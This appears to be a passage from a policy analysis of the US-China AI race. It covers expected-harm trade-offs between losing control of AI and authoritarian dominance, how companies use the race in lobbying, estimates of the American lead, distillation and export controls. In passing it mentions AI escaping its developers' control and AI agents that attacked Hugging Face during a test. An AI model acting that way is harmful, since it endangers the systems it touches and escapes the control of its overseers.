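Suppose that someone takes both dangers seriously and has to choose between racing and slowing down. Let p be the chance that people lose control of AI, whoever builds it. Let q be the chance that an authoritarian state gains a dominant lead if people keep control. Count lost control as a harm of 1, and authoritarian dominance as a harm of a. The expected harm is then

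p + (1 − p) × q × a.

The numbers below are invented to show how the choice works. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of lost control and, if control holds, a 10 percent chance of an authoritarian lead. Slowing down lowers the first to 5 percent but raises the second to 30 percent. Each of the other two rows changes one assumption about slowing down.

| Choice | p | q | Expected harm | Expected harm if a = 0.5 |
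|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15% | 10% | 0.15 + 0.085a | 0.193 |
| Slow down | 5% | 30% | 0.05 + 0.285a | 0.193 |
| Slow down, at a smaller cost to the lead | 5% | 15% | 0.05 + 0.1425a | 0.121 |
| Slow down while the rival races on | 15% | 30% | 0.15 + 0.255a | 0.278 |

Racing and slowing down are equally good when a is 0.5, meaning that authoritarian dominance is half as bad as lost control. Above that value, racing is the better choice, and below it, slowing down is. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about what to do if they assign different values to a.

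An early commenter on Tegmark's essay thought this comparison was the main point of disagreement. The commenter suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism quite likely if nobody acts to prevent it, while people who want to stop the race think it is much less likely than loss of control. The two outcomes may also differ in how bad they would be. If losing control means extinction, it is permanent, whereas dictatorships have so far always ended. Amodei would answer that AI could remove the usual ways they end. Anyone who thinks a permanent AI-run tyranny would be worse than extinction should set *a* above 1.

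If slowing down raises the chance of an authoritarian lead only to 15 percent, it is clearly better than racing. Racing would then be the better choice only if authoritarian dominance were more than about 1.7 times as bad as lost control. At a = 0.5, slowing down would be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of lost control only from 15 percent to 12.7 percent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much of the lead a slowdown would use up.

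Racing is the better choice if the rival doesn't slow down and the chance of lost control stays at 15 percent. An uncontrolled Chinese system would threaten Americans as much as an uncontrolled American one, so if the United States slowed down alone, it would give up part of its lead without becoming safer. Developers have this situation in mind when they say that others will build it anyway. But the 15 percent figure in this row depends on the rival being just as likely to lose control without American models to follow. If the American slowdown also delayed the rival, or if the extra research produced methods of control that both countries adopted, the chance would fall below 15 percent.

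The formula also shows why Yudkowsky and Soares have so little interest in China. An authoritarian lead adds to the expected harm only if people keep control of the system. If p is 95 percent whichever country builds the system and however long it takes, lowering q from 30 to 10 percent reduces the expected harm by only 0.01a, and the only choice that matters is whether anyone builds it at all.

A company can therefore say consistently that AI may escape control and that it must build AI before China does, but only if careful work can make control likely and the company has time for that work without losing its lead. The rival must also be likely to build the same systems whatever American companies do. Finally, authoritarian dominance must be bad enough, and racing must reduce its likelihood enough, to justify any extra risk of losing control that the race creates. Anthropic and OpenAI have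 written at length about authoritarian dominance and the rival, but they have offered much less evidence that control is achievable.

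## The objection that the race is a story that serves the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI say they must build powerful AI because a Chinese rival would build it anyway. Critics answer that the companies exaggerate the rivalry, since talk of a race brings them contracts, power plants and lighter regulation. Some also think the talk itself is dangerous, because a government that keeps hearing about a race may decide to enter one.

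### How talk could start a race

Well before ChatGPT came out, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI as a race, as well as the risks of an actual one, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They worried that developers could cut corners on safety and that countries could come into conflict, and they looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. But they also saw signs of a real race. Research groups were already competing for scarce talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead.

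A belief in a race can produce its own evidence. If American officials announce that they intend to dominate AI, Chinese officials have a reason to spend more on it, and the Americans can then point to that spending. Something similar happened after American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States built about a thousand in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union then built even more.

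There is a little evidence of this happening with AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by claiming that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how American rhetoric could weaken the people in China who most want to be careful.

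Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, made a stronger claim in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Matthew Rendall and his co-authors quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim leaves room for ordinary competition between Chinese and American companies, but he denies that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among American companies.

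### What the study of lobbying found

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh completed another paper, "When the Chips Are Down", with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. The paper traces how technology companies have used the race with China in their requests to Washington. Liu's article in Transformer draws heavily on it and sets the companies' advertisements, testimony and submissions beside the contracts, donations and government appointments of the same years. Some of her cases follow.

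| Year | Who cited the race with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, speaking to American intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
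| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in its submission on the AI Action Plan | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules, among much else |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Looser export controls |
| 2025 | Amodei | Tighter export controls |

Nvidia and Amodei both cite China as a rival but ask for opposite policies. Biden's officials also used the race to justify keeping chips from China, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips. Fear of China supports a particular policy only when combined with further assumptions, and companies tend to choose assumptions that suit their business.

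The people who spread the story often profited from it. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which he had said America needed to build.

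It is harder to show that the argument caused any of this. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI improved a great deal in those years, and the Pentagon might have wanted more of it without any lobbying. The best evidence of influence comes from people who have seen the argument work. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour AI regulation start talking instead about the need to beat the Chinese. Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

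Altman's 2017 pitch to officials is the clearest case in which the rival may have been invented. He told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". The *New Yorker*, which Liu cites, reported that one official later concluded Altman was just using the claim to sell OpenAI.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and paid for work at think tanks that influenced Biden's chip controls. Liu criticises those think tanks and Amodei, so the funding does not seem to have softened the article.

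The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, writes that since the mid-2010s the industry has used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. A review of the literature on the "AI cold war" by He and Heeks found critics who thought the story of a race served technology companies and defence contractors and exaggerated China's capabilities, though the criticism about capabilities has become less convincing over time.

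China's own regulations can also serve as an argument against regulating AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who cautioned against adopting regulations like China's. That warning fits poorly with the claim that American rules would let a less regulated rival win. China has required companies to register public chatbots with the government since 2023, and its developers have gained ground anyway. This shows that a country can regulate AI and still compete, though not that safety testing would be a small burden, since China's rules are mostly about political content.

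### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later joined the Trump administration. Rendall and his co-authors cite the recommendation as a sign of how far the race story had spread.

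The comparison with the Manhattan Project is more apt than the commission probably intended. A project can easily outlive the fear of a rival that started it, even if that fear was sincere. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work went on, and only one scientist is known to have left because of that finding.

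### The argument against safety rules

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, used the race with China as an argument against it. On a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, they told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 but gave other reasons, chiefly that it covered only the largest models, so it is unclear how much the China argument mattered.

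The lobbying has grown since then. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's competitive edge over China. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future that has raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

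Trump adopted the argument as soon as he returned to office, when he cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. The order had imposed what *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) calls basic safety reporting requirements. DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump cancelled it, and Sacks said the release proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But reporting safety tests takes some staff time and no chips, so the requirement can hardly explain how DeepSeek caught up. That September, Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

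For two years Amodei had been saying that democracies must not let China win. In September 2026 Trump accepted this premise and used it to reject a slowdown. Two days after Amodei called for pacing, *The New York Times* reported Trump's view that a smart president was enough to keep AI in check. Rendall and his co-authors quote Trump's explanation, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that America would stay ahead of China and everyone else.

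Trump's answer does not follow from the premise, because if the United States is as far ahead as he believes, it has more room for caution. But a short slogan about winning is easier to repeat than Amodei's full position. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appealed to competition with other countries in their 2025 submissions to the White House. The companies therefore helped to spread a story without being able to control how others used it.

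Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that Trump claimed credit for the race in July 2025. "America is the country that started the AI race," he said, and he promised that America would win it. Ó hÉigeartaigh could agree that America started the race, but not necessarily that it will win.

### What China is trying to build

The race story could be both useful to the companies and true, but Beijing's public plans suggest that it mainly wants to put AI to use rather than race to superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and its most urgent purposes are to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will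 "explore development paths" towards it.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also finds that Beijing thinks about AI mostly in terms of industry. The government wants AI to become a $100 billion industry and create over $1 trillion of value in other industries by 2030. But RAND says China's leaders also want AI for military purposes. China's use of AI can therefore worry its neighbours even if it isn't seeking superintelligence.

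The spending figures point the same way.

- Beijing has an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. Bank of China, which the state controls, has separately announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry over five years.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026. Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.
- Alibaba's AI plan was worth over $50 billion across three years. The largest American technology companies expected to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to one of the reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cites in his April 2026 testimony to Congress.

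These sums are not strictly comparable, because Chinese companies also get subsidised computing, and many of them could not buy enough advanced chips even if they had the money. How Beijing organises its compute is therefore more informative than how much it spends. RAND reports that Beijing is building a national network to pool computing power from many data centres. The network could help a state AGI project, but so far it serves many users, and Liu finds no concerted effort to concentrate compute as such a project would need.

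The heads of some Chinese laboratories talk about AGI differently from the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba want AGI, but he told Congress that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about other things, such as making models efficient. American executives also talk more about superintelligence than their government does, but the gap matters more in China because the CCP can redirect a company or take over its work.

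Chinese projects are also easy to misread. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Some Chinese robotics researchers may think they are on the most direct path to AGI, even though their work looks like industrial policy to someone who expects AGI to come from ever larger language models.

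#### Where the specialists disagree

Jeff Ding of George Washington University, on a panel published in *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo 2026), describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that spreads AI through its economy does best. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks the competition and its risks are real, but that Washington is wrong to build its strategy on the idea that the first country to AGI wins permanently.

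Others accept the companies' account of the race. AEI, a conservative think tank, reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the CCP, told a hearing that a decisive American lead is essential because AI is changing how countries fight and govern. The cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch told the same hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". *The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner, 2026) even claims that Chinese developers closed the gap at the CCP's direction. RAND more convincingly attributes most of China's growth in AI to innovation by private companies, with helpful but sometimes wasteful state support.

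Much of this disagreement is about what the public record can prove. Rendall and his co-authors say that China is not obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A government could hide its intentions but would struggle to hide the enormous data centres that the American approach to superintelligence requires.

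A harder problem is that export controls may have produced the behaviour that critics cite as evidence that China isn't racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explains that China has fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it makes more sense for it to spread AI through industry than for its laboratories to put everything into scale. If so, we can infer little from its modest aims about what it would do with as many chips as OpenAI has. A supporter of the controls could argue that China isn't racing because the controls prevented it.

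It seems most likely that Beijing wants strong AI for economic and military reasons, has not committed itself to superintelligence, and would change its mind if superintelligence began to look close. That justifies some of the fear of surveillance and hacking in Anthropic's essays, but it is much weaker support for the claim that if American companies stopped at some dangerous threshold, China would soon cross it.

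### What a motive proves

AI companies profit from fear of China, which is a reason to check their claims about China independently but does not show that the claims are false. Drug companies also profit from saying that their drugs work, and often the drugs do work, but regulators still ask for trials because the companies' word is not enough. The profit motive matters most for claims that outsiders can't check. Rendall and his co-authors compare the AI companies to earlier interest groups that knew more than the public did about a foreign threat and exaggerated it.

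The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* disregards this distinction when it calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". It does identify a motive. A Gallup poll in spring 2026 found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres being built in their area, so an industry that needs hundreds of them could benefit from a patriotic justification. But the unpopularity of data centres has no bearing on what the CCP would do with powerful AI.

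Many people also seem to believe the story. Axios reported in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to keeping China from winning in AI. Officials who kept raising the point in private probably believed it, even if they were wrong.

Chinese laboratories have meanwhile become real competitors. When Altman described a Chinese AGI project in 2017, no Chinese company was publicly close to building AGI. By 2026 several were releasing models not far behind the best American ones. A company can now point to named rivals and published test results, though this doesn't vindicate what Altman told the officials.

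Anthropic's defenders can add that the company asks for rules that cost American businesses money. Amodei told an Axios event in 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw the sales as an opportunity to spread American technology. But Nvidia and AMD are the ones that lose those sales. Anthropic buys chips, so it might even gain if fewer went to China. Revenue that Anthropic gives up itself is better evidence of its sincerity. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the CCP.

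### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of spreading fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one company in it, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He also said that the state laws Anthropic encouraged were harming start-ups. Sacks had invested in several technology companies, including xAI, so he was not a neutral judge.

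The charge is plausible in principle. Audits and safety tests burden a large company less than a start-up, and Anthropic was worth over $1 trillion when it listed its shares, according to Chris Miller in *The chip war's next battleground*. A limit on the speed of development would tend to keep today's leaders in front. Many of Anthropic's requests about China would also hurt companies that sell cheaper models or give them away. Miller reports that in November 2026 the American government sharply restricted China's access to overseas data centres, as Anthropic had asked, and that shares in Chinese AI companies slumped.

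The two accusations against the industry fit different companies. Andreessen Horowitz used China to oppose safety rules, while Anthropic supports both safety rules and measures against China. If Anthropic cared only about its profits, it would have been easier to ask for the measures against China and oppose regulation at home, as others did. Instead it endorsed a 2025 California law whose strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that covers Anthropic and exempts most start-ups. It also agreed, before any law required it, to let outside evaluators into the company, and it delayed training its next model.

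These commitments make pure self-interest an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's politics as a whole, but some of its requests deserve more suspicion than others. The safety rules would burden Anthropic, and the case for chip controls rests partly on evidence that outsiders can examine. A crackdown on distillation would burden Anthropic very little and would protect the product it sells. Outsiders also depend heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI for evidence of how much distillation occurs, because the companies hold the account records. Congress could reasonably ask to see those records before treating distillation as a threat to national security.

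## How large the American lead is and whether slowing down would lose it

American companies can slow down for safety without losing their lead only if the lead is longer than the delay, or if China slows down as well. In early 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted export controls to preserve a two-year lead, with part of that time used for safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. Most current estimates put the lead at well under a year, though it would probably be longer if Chinese laboratories had less American work to learn from.

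### What the estimates measure

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It has also compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same comparison for hacking ability alone. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports the range Amodei gave for the American lead in November 2026. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's work and estimates what the lead would be if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones closely.

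| Source | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models on the index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open models on the index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Closed and open models on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Amodei, in WPXI | American and Chinese models, in his own judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
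| ChinaTalk | American and Chinese models as things stand | About 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The same, if China could not follow American work | About 13 to 14 months |

The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and America. The strongest open models of mid-2026 were Chinese, but OpenAI has released an open model too, and Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. If a closed Chinese model were better than the open ones, China would be less than four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

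AISI found that open models had been 6 to 10 months behind on hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has narrowed. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025.

These comparisons mostly date a model from its public release, which hides part of the American lead. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to the lead to account for this. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening because of the models American companies haven't released, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

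Estimates of the American lead can differ by months depending on the starting date, as Anthropic's Mythos shows. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. In June, Tang predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If a Chinese equivalent arrived at the end of December, China would be six months behind counting from June and ten counting from February. The June date would matter to a customer, but a government worried about what a rival could do in secret would care about February.

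The lead may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a gap measured at four months would be nearly eight. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

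A lead of about six to nine months fits most of this evidence. But when progress speeds up, the same number of months can mean a larger difference in ability. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If other American companies sped up as much, a model seven months behind now lacks about twice as much progress as it would have a year earlier.

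### Kimi K3 and the case for a narrow gap

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the best evidence that China is close behind. Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that it had made everyone in the American AI community a little afraid, because American models had seemed to be pulling further ahead in the months before. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

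Kimi K3 did much worse at developing cyberattacks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, to see how far it could get towards a working attack on each. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the American models, and it failed at the hardest levels.

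The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so outsiders can collect far more examples of ordinary coding than of hacking. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. Whatever the cause, the American lead appears to be wide in hacking, which worries governments, but narrow in the work that businesses pay for. Kimi K3 therefore weakens OpenAI's commercial case for being ahead more than it weakens Anthropic's claim that America has a security advantage to protect.

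### Why a follower slows down when the leader does

Distillation and other ways of building on the leaders' work help Chinese laboratories keep up. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer who distils a model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask it. Published research saves Chinese researchers time by letting them concentrate on methods that have already worked.

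Waiting also saves money. American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. Vendors often sell the same products to others months later for much less. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, one of two identical laboratories waits a few months, pays a tenth of the price and gets the same results, so it can spend the savings on something else.

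All of these benefits depend on someone else going first. If American companies discover less, there is less to copy, and if they keep their finished models private, outsiders can't train on those models' answers.

ChinaTalk relies on IFP for the size of the effect. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past progress, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, to close to the seven months Epoch AI measured. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is a little greater, because it includes more than distillation.

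The evidence for IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is scarce and includes DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling R1. If Chinese engineers got more out of each chip, IFP would be crediting distillation with gains that came from their skill. ChinaTalk doubts that they did because more compute allows more experiments, an argument Anthropic also makes. It also points out that Chinese innovations do little to close the gap because they help American companies too.

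Some specialists think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that it gives a new model a useful start in reasoning, but says that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, which would continue without access to American models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February had very mixed effects, and notes that nobody knows how much use went undetected. If these specialists are right, Chinese laboratories would keep more of their speed during an American slowdown.

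The companies themselves can't easily agree with the sceptics. mtslive's *America First* points out that some people argue both that China depends on copying American models and that China would overtake America if American companies slowed down. The more China depends on copying, the less likely it is to overtake. The article calls its conclusion speculative because nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

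#### Catching up and overtaking

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a laboratory with little compute can keep up with rivals that have more: improving algorithms and data faster than they do, reproducing their innovations, or training on their models' outputs. Only faster improvement gives it a real chance of overtaking them, although a laboratory that has caught up by copying is in a better position to overtake later.

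If every American company stopped improving its models today, Chinese laboratories would match them in about seven months at their present pace, or in 13 or 14 months if they had to do all the work themselves. The actual time would probably be somewhere in between, because they could still learn from the American models already released, but would learn less as they caught up. To move ahead, they would then have to make their own discoveries with much less compute than the American companies had used.

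Mowshowitz also doubts that China would go on to push the frontier very far. But the United States would lose its lead even if China only drew level, and Anthropic's argument that a close race makes developers careless would apply as soon as that happened.

### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown that it considers politically realistic and possibly effective. One limits what companies put into development, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. The other lets them build at full speed but makes them wait longer before releasing each new model.

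#### Limits on inputs

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would erase a sizable part of America's lead but probably not all of it. This is because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the American lead a slowdown would lose. If 16 times as much compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. American companies would therefore lose about 3.25 months if they gave up half their compute. That would reduce an observed lead of seven months to a little under four, or somewhat more than that if Chinese laboratories also slowed down because they had less to copy.

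That is the loss from halving compute once and then letting it grow at its usual rate. A fixed cap would lose more of the lead each year as China added chips. The calculation also assumes that compute will keep producing progress at the old rate, and limits on automated research make that assumption doubtful. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, a Chinese laboratory that automates its research while American ones hold back could gain much more than calculated here. It would still need enough chips to run the automated researchers, so effective export controls would make the slowdown safer.

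#### Delayed releases

ChinaTalk expects delayed releases to preserve the real gap and possibly widen it. Suppose Chinese laboratories gain six months by following America. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, those laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. Publicly available American models would then be older, so China may appear to be catching up, but the best American models would still be improving inside the companies.

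Delaying model releases to keep training data from Chinese companies works only if nearly all the leading American companies take part. Moonshot found it increasingly difficult to collect training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026, so it turned to models from Google and Meta, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A company that delays by itself may therefore lose customers without depriving its Chinese rivals of much data. A longer delay also gives spies more time and more reason to steal an unreleased model.

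ChinaTalk admits that delaying releases isn't pacing, since capabilities keep growing at the same speed. Delays give a company more time to test a model before the public gets it, but they don't protect anyone from a model that escapes control inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Limits on inputs address that danger more directly, but they reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two, so that the follower loses access to new models while the leader slows down somewhat.

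American companies would lose revenue in either case, though ChinaTalk notes that it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

#### Blocking distillation without a delay

Companies can also release their models while trying to make them harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers obtain 90 to 99 percent less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

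These are the companies' own figures, and the method has gaps. Some Chinese resellers of Claude access also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

Coding agents are especially hard to protect from copying because users can see the steps they take, such as editing files and running tests. A Chinese laboratory can copy those steps and use tests to check whether the code works. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed roughly 16 million exchanges to Chinese laboratories, about 13 million of them from a MiniMax campaign focused on agentic coding. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most, and is closest to America, in agentic coding. This is also the most useful skill for automating AI research, so the American lead may be smallest in the area most important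 to recursive self-improvement.

### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander argued in a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that ordinary safety rules would barely reduce America's lead. He looks at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers.

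Alexander estimates that the testing might cost a company $25 million, a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for requirements that are likely to come later, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

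He puts America's advantage in compute at about ten times, worth one to two years. If rules raise the cost of training by 2 percent, American companies can train models about 9.8 times as large as China's instead of 10 times. The effect on the lead can be estimated as

lead = T × log₁₀(R),

where R is America's compute advantage and T is what a tenfold advantage is worth, here 12 to 24 months. The results for several of his cases are as follows.

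| Case | Compute advantage | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| No new safety rules | 10 times | 12 to 24 months |
| Rules add 2 percent to costs | 9.8 times | 11.9 to 23.8 months |
| Rules double costs | 5 times | 8.4 to 16.8 months |
| No chip smuggling | 31 times | 18 to 36 months |
| America sells advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

The 2 percent increase in training costs would shorten America's lead by three to six days. The row in which rules double the cost of training is Alexander's worst case. It assumes that he has underestimated the cost of such rules tenfold and that there are ten of them. Even then, America would lose less of its lead than if it sold China advanced chips. Alexander finds it strange that some people who oppose safety rules for fear of China also support those sales.

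The implied leads are longer than the observed lead because they ignore what China gains by copying, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies. The figures for smuggling and chip sales come from IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026, not how much it already had.

Alexander thinks safety rules might even help America. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He worries more about rules that burden the businesses using AI, such as Colorado's requirement for yearly discrimination assessments, because China hopes to win by applying AI widely rather than by having the best model.

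His estimate is a good argument against the claim that testing and reporting would lose the race. It is much less relevant to pacing, which deliberately delays development. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days might cost a company almost nothing and still set it back by weeks.

### What export controls have achieved

Export controls have helped keep America's advantage in compute much larger than its advantage in models. But smuggling weakens the controls, and IFP projects that it cuts America's advantage in new compute by about two thirds.

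Renting chips in foreign data centres was another large gap until 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule took effect. The rule requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips outside the United States. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case.

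#### Signs of a Chinese slowdown

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Business Times, that two leading Chinese laboratories faced delays. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its large GLM-5.5 model, and the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. Its next large model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

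These reports come from unnamed sources, and most of the rule's effect is still a forecast. The rule can hardly explain why Z.ai was already behind schedule a few days after it took effect. One source partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation, which had also slowed Moonshot. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size.

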